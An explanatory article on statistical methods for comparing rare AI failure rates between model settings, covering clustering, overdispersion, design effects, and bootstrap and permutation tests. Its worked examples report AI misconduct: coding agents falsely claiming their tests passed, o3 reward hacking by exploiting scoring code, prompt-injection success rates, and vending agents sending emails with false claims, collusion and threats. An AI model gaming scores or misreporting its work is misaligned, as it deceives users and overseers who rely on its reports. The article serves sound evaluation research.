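# Comparing rare failure rates between AI model settings: extreme sessions and sample size

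## What is being counted and compared

Comparing rare failure rates means running one AI model under two settings, counting how often a particular failure occurs under each, and deciding whether the two frequencies really differ. Counting is necessary because a language model does not behave the same way every time. It picks its words partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistics of AI testing, also lists hardware, the surrounding environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. A modest number of runs averages out most of this variation when the failure is common, but when it is rare, a handful of runs may produce all the observed failures, and the comparison then depends heavily on how the evaluator counts them.

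### Configurations, sessions and events

A configuration, or setting, is one way of running a model. It includes the reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model writes out its reasoning before answering), the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools the model may use and the numerical precision of the computation. Developers also use the word for differences in safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model, with identical weights (the numbers learned in training) but different restrictions.

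OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two reasoning-effort settings of one model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" and 50.6% at "max". Behavior that common is fairly easy to measure, but failures that occur in one session out of fifty, or one in ten thousand, are harder to measure.

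A session is one run of a model, from the first prompt to the end. It may be a single question and answer, or hours of work by an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task. Each reply is a turn. The evaluator works from the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines this as the log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. An event is one occurrence of the failure.

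Suppose the failure is a coding agent reporting that its tests passed when it ran none. *Why do models task game* classifies false claims of completion as "task gaming", which means appearing to finish a task without finishing it. An evaluator might give the agent the same programming jobs at low and high reasoning effort and count the false reports at each level.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real coding sessions for reports of this kind. It used a judge, a language model that reads transcripts and labels whether the failure occurred. The judge collects the agent's claims and checks the transcript for evidence of each. If the agent wrote "tests pass" but no command in the log ran a test, the claim is unsupported. An honest "I did not run the tests" does not count against the agent.

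An evaluator must also decide what counts as one event. An agent may write "all tests pass" in a progress update, again in the note attached to its code, and again in the final summary. This could count as one falsehood or three. Transluce avoided the question by having the judge give each transcript a single yes-or-no flag, however many false claims it contained. Counting every turn with a false report would give a larger total from the same transcripts, and perhaps a much larger count for a few of them.

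### Three quantities

Say an evaluator has run n sessions in one configuration, and session i has tᵢ turns and xᵢ events. At least three summaries could go by the name of "the failure rate":

- The **pooled rate** is all the events divided by all the turns, Σxᵢ / Σtᵢ. Dividing by n instead gives a pooled rate per session, which is the average number of events in a session.
- The **average session rate** starts from each session's own rate, xᵢ / tᵢ, and takes the mean of those n rates.
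- The **affected share** is the number of sessions with at least one event, divided by n.

If one session has 10 turns and another has 190, and each contains one false report, the pooled rate is 2 events in 200 turns, or 1% per turn. The individual session rates are 10% and about 0.5%, which average to 5.3%. Both sessions contain a false report, so the affected share is 100%.

Both rates are arithmetically correct, but they weight the sessions differently. Pooling gives every turn the same weight, so the long session supplies 95% of the denominator. Averaging by session gives the short session half the weight, although it holds only 5% of the turns. The chance of finding a false report is 1% for a turn picked at random from all the turns, and 5.3% for a turn picked at random from a randomly chosen session.

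The pooled rate per turn and the average session rate are equal when all sessions are the same length. Real sessions rarely are, and the setting under study can itself change their length. Suppose that higher reasoning effort lets the agent finish the 190-turn job in 90 turns, again with one false report in each session. The agent makes as many false reports as before on the same two jobs, but the pooled rate per turn doubles from 1% to 2%. The average session rate rises only from 5.3% to 5.6%, and the affected share does not change.

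Anthropic publishes both a pooled rate and an affected share for one kind of test, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In the version where the agent operates a computer screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Scenarios correspond to sessions here, and attempts to turns. With a protective filter on, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1.46% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and 1.04% when it did not, so the pooled rate was 1.4 times as high with reasoning. Attacks succeeded at least once in 4 of the 14 scenarios in both settings, so the affected share was the same.

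The ranking of two models in the same test depended on whether attempts or scenarios were counted. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 by attempts, with 2 successful attacks out of 2,800 (0.07%) against 5 out of 2,800 (0.18%), but worse by scenarios, at 2 of 14 against 1 of 14. Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as indistinguishable from noise, which is surely right.

### Standard errors, intervals, p-values and power

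An evaluator who repeated the whole experiment would get a somewhat different rate by chance. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that endless repetition would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula. When a share p of n independent trials fails, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If evaluators repeatedly build intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value.

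The interval formula needs care when failures are rare. In one test in OpenAI's card, a behavior appeared in 2 of 500 samples, or 0.4%. This gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points and an interval from −0.15% to 0.95%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. The formula relies on an approximation that holds for large samples, and a sample with only two failures is small for this purpose. Methods designed for small counts give a range of roughly 0.05% to 1.4%.

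It also assumes that the trials are independent, and the turns of one session usually are not. An agent that has claimed its tests passed may well repeat the claim later in the session. A clustered standard error allows for this by treating the session or task, rather than the single event, as the independent unit. On a reading test in which several questions share a passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the unclustered one. Even without grouping, noise can make two tests of the same model differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a statistics library for evaluators.

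To compare two settings, researchers use the 95% confidence interval around the difference between their rates. If it excludes zero, they call the difference statistically significant at the 5% level. They can also test for a difference with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two settings had the same true rate.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method of forecasting failure rates with an older one across nine categories of failure. If neither method were better, the advantage in each category could as easily have gone the other way, which makes 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The p-value was 0.0469, or 24 patterns in 512. By convention, anything under 0.05 counts as significant, so this result was narrowly significant. Against a different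 baseline, the p-value was 0.6567, so chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to the new method about two times in three.

A p-value is not the probability that the two rates are equal, and a large one does not show that they are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Power can be very low when failures are rare. If one session in 20 contains the failure, an evaluator who runs 20 sessions will see no failures about 36% of the time. Miller recommends calculating power when planning an evaluation, to check whether it can answer the question.

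### Denominators

Even a precise rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a rate of, and published reports divide by quite different things.

| Source | Failure | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Severe overselling of the agent's own work | Real coding sessions | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Final self-report that contradicts what the model did | Training episodes | 0.18% |
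| Anthropic | Getting around restrictions during internal use | Monitored completions | Under 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Misaligned action that a user would strongly object to | Simulated coding tasks, final turn only | 0.063% |
| Williams and colleagues | Using a browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search | Conversations, final turn only | 35.2 per 100,000 |

Transluce and Anthropic both tried to measure nearly the same failure, an agent misreporting its own work, and their figures differ tenfold. We can conclude very little from that difference because they used different models, tasks and scoring methods. Transluce's judge reads the whole session and scores it at its worst point, so a false claim counts even if the agent later retracts it. Anthropic's classifier checks the final self-report and flags only clear-cut cases.

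A completion is a still smaller unit, a single output from the model, and a long agent session can contain hundreds of them. Suppose a failure occurs in 0.01% of completions and a typical session has 100 completions. If failures are independent, about 1% of sessions contain one. If each affected session has ten failures, only 0.1% of sessions are affected. Converting a rate per completion into a rate per session therefore requires knowing how the failures cluster, which can't be worked out from a published rate alone.

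Units can also vary within a single text. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, gives the method's limit as one failure in 200,000 messages and the study's size as 1.3 million conversations, and elsewhere quotes rates "in 100k" without naming the unit. This does little harm there because the graders labeled only one message in each conversation, but it would matter a good deal in a study that judged every turn. "Session" is ambiguous too. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, where one model probes another for bad behavior, one investigation session can contain dozens of separate conversations.

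An evaluator who compares two settings of one model can use the same denominator for both, but must still choose how to count failures that cluster in a few sessions. This choice can decide the result. For example, three sessions in each setting might contain failures, with 28 failures in one of those six sessions. Some evaluators would count every event, reasoning that each false report is a failure in its own right. Others would count affected sessions, so that a session with 28 false reports weighs the same as a session with one. A compromise is to count events but limit the weight of any extreme session, meaning one with far more events than the others in its setting.

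## How one extreme session distorts a pooled rate

Suppose an evaluator runs a coding agent for 20 sessions under setting A and 20 under setting B. Every session lasts 50 turns, and the evaluator counts the turns in which the agent falsely reports that its tests passed. Under A, three sessions contain one false report each. Under B, two sessions contain one each and a third contains 28. The other 34 sessions have no false reports.

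| | Sessions | Events | Events per session | Affected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Setting B | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Setting B without the 28-event session | 19 | 2 | 0.105 | 10.5% |

The pooled failure rate is ten times as high under B as under A. Without the session that has 28 failures, the rate ratio (B's rate divided by A's) drops from 10 to 0.70, and B looks safer. The affected share is the same in both settings.

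One of the 40 sessions supplies 28 of the 33 events, or 85%. Excluding it shows only how much the pooled rate depends on it. Whether an evaluator should ever report a rate without such a session is a separate question. The 0.70 figure is also weak evidence, since it rests on two failures against three.

### Why the usual test goes wrong

The usual test treats the 33 events as independent. Both settings ran for 1,000 turns, so if their true rates were equal, the events would split between A and B like 33 tosses of a fair coin. The probability that three or fewer come from A is (1 + 33 + 528 + 5,456)/2³³, or about 0.0000007. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a p-value of about 0.0000014, roughly one in 700,000.

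The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly treats the 33 false reports as independent coin tosses. One session produced 28 of them, so all 28 were counted under the same setting, and that session had a one in two chance of occurring under B rather than A.

If events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the number per session follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Setting A fits this well, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.13. Setting B has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 39, which is 26 times what a Poisson distribution would give. This excess variation is called overdispersion. If B's counts were Poisson, the probability of a session with 28 or more events would be below one in 10²⁵.

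Overdispersion increases the standard error of a rate, which is calculated from the variance. With a Poisson variance, the standard error of B's rate is √(1.5/20), or 0.27 events per session. With the observed variance, it is √(39/20), or 1.4, almost as large as the rate itself. Tests that treat the session as the unit account for this extra variance and give far weaker evidence of a difference.

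Medical researchers have the same difficulty with falls among the elderly, as Kuramoto, Sobolev and Donaldson explain in *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events* (2008). About one person in three over the age of 65 falls at least once a year, and almost half of those fall repeatedly. A common remedy is the gamma-Poisson model, which multiplies the average rate by a "frailty" that varies from person to person, with a mean of 1 and a variance of θ. If the average count is μ, the variance of the counts is μ + θμ², and when θ = 0 the model reduces to the Poisson. Setting B would need a θ of about 17, which means the standard deviation of its sessions' underlying rates would be about four times their average.

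In the gamma-Poisson model, some sessions are more prone to failure than others from the start. A session might instead begin like any other until its first failure makes more failures likely. Both processes can produce the same failure totals per session, so an evaluator needs the transcripts to tell them apart.

### The influence of one session

A short calculation shows how far a single session can move a pooled rate. Say the other sessions in a setting contain X events in T turns, so that their pooled rate is r = X/T. Add a session with x events in t turns. The rate becomes (X + x)/(T + t), and subtracting r gives the change:

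(x − r·t) / (T + t)

The numerator is the number of events in the session minus the number expected in a session of that length at rate r. The denominator is the total number of turns, including the new ones.

In setting B, the 19 sessions other than the extreme one have 2 false reports in 950 turns, a rate of 0.21% per turn. At that rate, a 50-turn session would average 0.105 false reports. The extreme session has 28, so it raises the pooled rate by (28 − 0.105)/1,000, or 2.79 percentage points, to 3%. A session with one false report would have raised it by 0.09 points.

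When failures are rare, one session can raise the pooled rate much more than it can lower it. A session cannot have fewer than zero failures, so a session with none lowers B's rate by at most 0.01 points. After the extreme session, B would need 265 more sessions with no failures to bring its pooled rate back to 0.21%.

A session's length affects the pooled rate only in relation to its number of failures. A 500-turn session with one false report barely changes the rate here, because 0.21% of 500 turns is about one false report.

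One session's effect on the pooled rate is inversely proportional to the number of sessions. A 28-event session adds about 1.4 events per session to the rate when there are 20 sessions, 0.14 when there are 200 and 0.014 when there are 2,000. If the background rate is 0.105 events per session, the evaluator needs about 2,650 sessions to keep the extreme session from changing it by more than a tenth.

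That calculation assumes that no more extreme sessions occur. If one session in 20 is this extreme, a study of 2,000 sessions will contain about 100 of them. Each has little influence, but together they add 1.4 events per session to the average, so the pooled rate of 1.5 was correct. If only one session in 1,000 is this extreme, the true rate is about 0.13. A study of 20 sessions will usually include no extreme sessions and give a rate slightly too low, but about one study in 50 will include one and give a rate more than ten times too high.

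An evaluator who has seen one extreme session in 20 cannot tell which of these is true, because the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of such sessions runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

### Why failures cluster

Before writing each reply, a language model reads the session so far, including its own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether those mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them at every turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering.

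Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found something similar in ordinary conversations. They showed models a dialogue in which the assistant had already given a wrong answer, then posed the problem again. After five such turns, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems fell by 36% on average. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three smaller models fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five.

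Both experiments inserted the errors deliberately, so they show causation and not just correlation. But the errors were wrong answers, and false reports about tests may not follow the same pattern. The results on reasoning also differ somewhat, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy in the second experiment even though it could reason briefly before answering. This matters when comparing two levels of reasoning effort, because the first false report might be equally likely at both levels but more likely to lead to others at one of them. Extreme sessions would then be a real effect of the setting, though a small study would still measure that effect poorly.

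Agents also get stuck in loops. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes a 2026 case of an agent asked to calculate an average profit. It found the right answer early, then kept rereading the file and recomputing the same number until it ran out of turns. If a failure recurs on every turn of a loop, one fault produces as many events as there are turns left.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured looping in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under two settings. In one, the agent kept its full history. In the other, it replaced older material with summaries to save space. An action counted as looping if it repeated an earlier tool call and got back the same result. Summarizing roughly doubled the share of runs with at least one looping action, from 29.0% to 57.3%, but it multiplied the number of looping actions per task by more than 3.5. This pooled rate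 rose more than the share of affected runs because the average looping run also contained more looping actions, reaching 6.5 with summaries.

Forgetting was part of the cause in this case. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of the agent's latest call from its history, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. An agent can therefore repeat a completed step because the record of it is missing, as well as repeat a mistake because it is still in the history.

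The definition of a loop also affects the count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetition only when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row. Under that rule, an agent that makes the same call every other turn would have no events.

The third cause is the tasks themselves. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring code or the test setup instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections. On RE-Bench, another collection, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one RE-Bench task it did so in every run.

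METR suggests that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and perhaps brought it to mind. Part of the gap may also come from differences in detection, because METR read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where high scores had exposed cheating, but relied on another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST.

The rate across both collections would depend mostly on the share of runs from each. At the rates METR found, the same model would reward hack in about 3.6% of runs if 10% of them were on RE-Bench, and in about 6.6% if 20% were.

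Changing the instructions made less difference than changing the task. METR ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several wordings, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer likely intended. An added instruction had a larger effect in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. On a task about speeding up training, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 when the prompt included an instruction about the situation.

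### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express how much information clustering costs. Score each turn 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not. Suppose each score has variance v and any two turns of the same session have correlation ρ. The variance of the total over m turns then has two parts: m terms of v, one for each turn, and m(m − 1) terms of ρv, one for each ordered pair of turns. These add up to mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent turns would give mv, so clustering multiplies the variance by

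1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of turns by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent turns that would give the same precision. The effective sample size equals the actual number of turns when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, every turn in a session has the same outcome, so a 50-turn session provides only as much information as one turn.

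The correlation ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between sessions rather than within them. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it for agents that attempted the same questions up to 64 times each. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They consider a high value desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently on a given question. But it also means that repeated attempts at one question add little to the precision of the overall rate.

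Other kinds of cluster have the same effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts are variations on a few templates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each, so each prompt had 20 answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule.

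| Source | Cluster | m | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur, illustration | Prompts from one template | 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 29% of the prompts |
| *Who Gets Named* | Answers to one prompt | 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 407 of 2,400 answers |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions on one rule | 45 | 0.896 | About 40 | 127 to 133 questions |
| Setting B | Turns of one session | 50 | 0.53 | 27 | 37 of 1,000 turns |

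In *DiagnosticIQ*, correcting for clustering widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The three leading models, which had scored within a point of one another, were no longer distinguishable.

The figures for setting B assume that each false report falls in a different turn. If turns were independent, the session counts would have a variance of 50 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 1.46. The actual variance is 39, which gives a design effect of about 27. But this estimate depends heavily on the extreme session. Without it, B's design effect is about 1, and so is A's. An evaluator who had run only setting A would have concluded that failures do not cluster, when an extreme session might just not have occurred yet. A small pilot study is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the design effect of a rare failure.

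Kaur recommends counting a whole sequence of messages as one trial when each message depends on the reply to the previous one. An expert who sends a model a hundred probing messages in this way has run one trial.

Clustering can make comparisons easier when every model gets the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* gave every prompt to every model, so a prompt that tended to draw out names did so for all of them, and comparing models within each prompt removed that source of variation. Applying the design effect to those comparisons would have increased the estimated uncertainty when it should have been reduced. An evaluator who runs the same tasks under settings A and B can likewise remove variation from tasks that tend to produce the failure under both. This doesn't remove the effect of a loop that starts by chance in one session, because the other setting has no matching loop to offset it.

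### Clustering in a simulated market

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with real data from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several AI agents, typically four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and email one another. Across 20 simulations, agents based on 13 models sent 2,583 emails. A judge model labeled each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers counted 325 emails (12.58%) as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Misaligned emails were not rare in this study, but clustering affects the pooled rate in the same way as it does for rare failures.

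If the emails were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11.3% to 13.9%. Li and colleagues instead used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 20 whole simulations at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate. They did this many times to see how much the rate varied. Their interval runs from 8.88% to 16.61%.

That interval is about three times as wide as one that treats the emails as independent. Miller found a similar gap on a reading test. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the design effect is about 9, and the 2,583 emails carry about as much information as 280 independent ones. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it comes from resampling only 20 simulations.

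An intraclass correlation of only about 0.06 gives a design effect of 9 here, because a simulation contains 129 emails on average. A correlation that would hardly matter over five turns can therefore dominate the variance of a pooled rate when agent sessions run to several hundred turns.

Some of the correlation may come from the agents' exchanges. When an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor, the odds that its next email to that competitor was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. An agent's own earlier misaligned emails predicted further ones about as strongly. These associations are observational, so a shared cause, such as a difficult stretch of the simulated year, could explain part of them.

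Counting affected simulations or agent-runs gives a very different result. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations and in 59 of 79 agent-runs (74.7%), where an agent-run is one agent's year in business. Because every simulation was affected, the share of affected simulations can't be used for ranking. Even by agent-run, every model sent at least one misaligned email in half or more of its runs.

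The rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. For a model with 21 emails, one email changes the rate by nearly five percentage points. If its true rate were 12.58%, the margin of error would be about 14 points even if the emails were independent, compared with 3 points for a model with 469 emails. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as descriptive. The most prolific model supplied 18% of all the emails and the least prolific under 1%, so the pooled rate of 12.58% mostly reflects the models that wrote the most.

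## The case for counting every event

A company that deploys the coding agent for 100,000 sessions will want to know how many false reports its users will receive. If the true rate is 0.15 per session in setting A and 1.5 in setting B, users will receive about 15,000 false reports under A and 150,000 under B. The expected total is the number of sessions multiplied by the average number of events per session, which the pooled rate estimates. The affected share and the median would not reveal the difference, because both settings have false reports in 15% of sessions and a median of zero.

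Another argument for counting every event is that harm adds up. Each false report is another chance for a user to release untested code, so a session with 28 of them can do more damage than a session with one. This argument is more convincing when the 28 reports are about 28 pieces of work than when they repeat one claim, but an evaluator who records only that the session failed can't distinguish these two cases.

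Drug trials often count every event. Sun, Amoafo and Qu (2026), in *An Empirical Method for Analyzing Count Data*, define the event rate in a diabetes trial as all episodes of low blood sugar divided by the total follow-up time, so a patient with ten episodes adds ten to the total. They advise against averaging the patients' individual rates, because a patient who has one episode and soon drops out gets a very high rate.

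The pooled rate per session is also unbiased, meaning that its average over many studies equals the true rate. If one session in 20 under B is extreme, a study of 20 sessions will give a rate far too low if it includes none and far too high if it includes two or three, but these errors cancel over many studies. If every evaluator discarded extreme sessions, every study would give a rate of about 0.1 instead of 1.5, and combining a hundred studies would not correct the error. Counting every event also means the evaluator does not have to decide which sessions are extreme, a decision that is easy to bias toward a preferred answer.

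Counting every event produces a very uncertain estimate. People who favor this approach accept that, and ask only that the evaluator report the uncertainty honestly. Some methods for doing so assume only that the sessions are independent, while others also assume a mathematical form for how failures vary between sessions.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller's formula for the clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds a correction. Let sᵢ꜀ be the score of turn i in session c, which is 1 for a false report and 0 otherwise. Let s̄ be the average over all n turns and SE₀ the ordinary standard error. Then

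SE = √[ SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄) ]

The triple sum runs over every pair of different turns in the same session. If the turns of a session tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If turns are independent, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives approximately SE₀.

There is a quicker way to compute the same number. For each session, take the number of events minus the number expected at the average rate, and square it. Add up the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In setting B the average is 1.5 events per session:

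- The 17 sessions without false reports contribute 1.5² each, or 38.25 in all.
- The two sessions with one false report contribute 0.5² each, or 0.5 in all.
- The extreme session contributes 26.5², or 702.25.

The total is 741, and one session accounts for 95% of it. Dividing the square root of the total, 27.2, by 1,000 turns gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points on a rate of 3%. The ordinary formula gives 0.54 points, so clustering makes the standard error five times as large.

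On benchmarks, the effect depends on how closely the grouped questions are related. Miller found the threefold increase mentioned earlier on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

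An evaluator must also decide what the cluster is. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluator drew at random. For the coding agent this is the session, or the task if several sessions attempt the same one. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 agent trials on only 24 tasks and clustered by task. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, agents treated it as a problem in 58.8% of 374 trials, with an interval from 45.7% to 71.2%. Treating the trials as independent would have given an interval of roughly 54% to 64%, so the 374 trials provided about as much precision as 57 independent ones.

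To compare A with B, the evaluator divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. Welch's t-test does this without assuming that the two settings have equal variance. The difference is 1.35 events per session and its standard error is 1.40, so t is about 0.97. The p-value is about 0.35, compared with one in 700,000 when the evaluator treated the 33 events as independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 4.3.

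A session with 2,800 false reports would not have changed this conclusion. If one session out of n has x events and the others have none, the average and the standard error are both x/n, so their ratio is 1 however large x is. A single extreme session therefore can't make a difference significant in Welch's test. This prevents a fluke from producing a significant result, but it also means the test can miss the first sign of a serious problem. With 20 sessions per setting, B would need four equally extreme sessions, with no failures anywhere else in either setting, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

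### The session bootstrap

The session bootstrap works like the cluster bootstrap in the Vending-Bench Arena study, with sessions in place of simulations. The evaluator resamples 20 whole sessions from each setting, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two pooled rates. After doing this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

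In setting B, the result of each draw depends almost entirely on how many copies of the extreme session it contains.

| Copies of the extreme session | Share of resamples | Typical events per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.3 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 5.7 or more |

The 36% is (19/20)²⁰, the chance that 20 draws all miss one particular session. The resampled rates fall into separate clusters, with almost nothing between about 0.4 and 1.4. The interval for the difference between B and A runs from about −0.2 to 4.25. Its lower end comes from resamples without the extreme session and its upper end from resamples with three copies, so both ends depend on how often one session was drawn.

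The same thing happens in published results. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave 15 tasks to agents built on models small enough for one consumer graphics card, with five attempts per task. The best agent passed 74 of 75 attempts, or 98.7%, with a bootstrap interval of 96.0% to 100%. The upper limit comes from resamples that leave out the task with the failed attempt, and the lower limit comes from resamples that include it three times, since 3 failures in 75 is a 4% failure rate. A standard exact method for small counts, treating all 75 attempts as independent, gives an upper limit of 7.2% for the failure rate. Accounting for clustering should widen an interval, but the bootstrap made it narrower because there was only one failure to resample.

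For most of their results, clustering did have the expected effect. Intervals based on tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those based on attempts. That corresponds to a design effect of about 2.25, so 75 attempts carried about as much information as 33 independent ones.

More seriously, the bootstrap cannot draw a session that never occurred. If one session in 20 is extreme, 36% of studies with 20 sessions will contain none, and their intervals will end at around 0.3 events per session, far below the true rate of 1.5. A nominal 95% interval will then include the true rate at most 64% of the time. Welch's interval has the same defect, so setting A's small standard error of 0.08 does not rule out extreme sessions under A.

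### The permutation test

A permutation test assumes that the setting makes no difference to any session. If so, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the 40 sessions into two groups of 20 was equally likely. The evaluator shuffles the sessions between the settings, recalculates the difference, and repeats. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one. Each session moves as a whole, so the 28 false reports always stay together.

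The shared example is simple enough to work out by hand. If j of the five sessions with one false report land in the same group as the extreme session, that group has 28 + j events and the other has 5 − j, a difference of 23 + 2j. The observed difference is 27, with j = 2, so the p-value is the probability that j is at least 2. The chance that j is 0 is 2.7% and the chance that it is 1 is 16.0%, so the p-value is 0.81.

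Every shuffle produces a difference of at least 23, so a difference of 27 is unremarkable. The p-value depends only on which setting each of the five minor sessions is assigned to, not on the size of the extreme session. It would still be 0.81 if the extreme session had 2,800 false reports.

This also explains why Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.35 for the same data. The test compares t with a bell-shaped distribution, in which values above 2 or below −2 occur now and then. But across all possible divisions of these 40 sessions, the size of t stays between 0.82 and 1.19. The bell-shaped distribution is therefore wrong for these data, and 0.81 is the better p-value.

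Neither figure shows that the settings are equally safe. If the sessions are independent, the permutation test controls false alarms even in small samples, but it has little power when a few sessions contain nearly all the events. If the only failures were extreme sessions and all of them were in B, B would need five to bring the p-value below 0.05.

### When there are few clusters

With four such sessions, the methods would give different results. Only 1.2% of bootstrap resamples would omit all four, so the bootstrap interval would exclude zero. Welch's test would also be significant (p = 0.04), but the permutation test would not (p = 0.11).

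Agarwal and Jain (2026) reported a disagreement of this kind in *FIRE*. They tested short instructions that a program inserts when an agent reaches a situation that preceded earlier failures, such as trying to finish before checking that a server will keep running. Both are founders of the company that develops the software. They mainly compared these instructions with generic ones inserted at the same moments. In two attempts at each of 14 tasks, agents passed 17 of 28 attempts with the targeted instructions and 10 of 28 with the generic ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. The bootstrap over tasks gave an interval from 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but a permutation test gave p = 0.061.

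Because every task appears under both conditions, the permutation test randomly flips the sign of each task's difference, like the test Williams and colleagues used to compare forecasting methods. The number of tasks that changed therefore limits how small the p-value can be. In a smaller experiment on seven tasks, one model went from 7 successes in 21 attempts to 19. Five tasks improved and none got worse. If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would agree 2 times in 32, so the p-value was 0.063 despite the large improvement. A bootstrap of those seven tasks would miss all five improved ones in only about one of every 6,400 resamples, so its interval would comfortably exclude zero.

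Agarwal and Jain reported both results for the 14 tasks and called the effect large but not settled. This seems right, because the bootstrap interval is probably too narrow with 14 tasks and the permutation test can easily miss a real effect.

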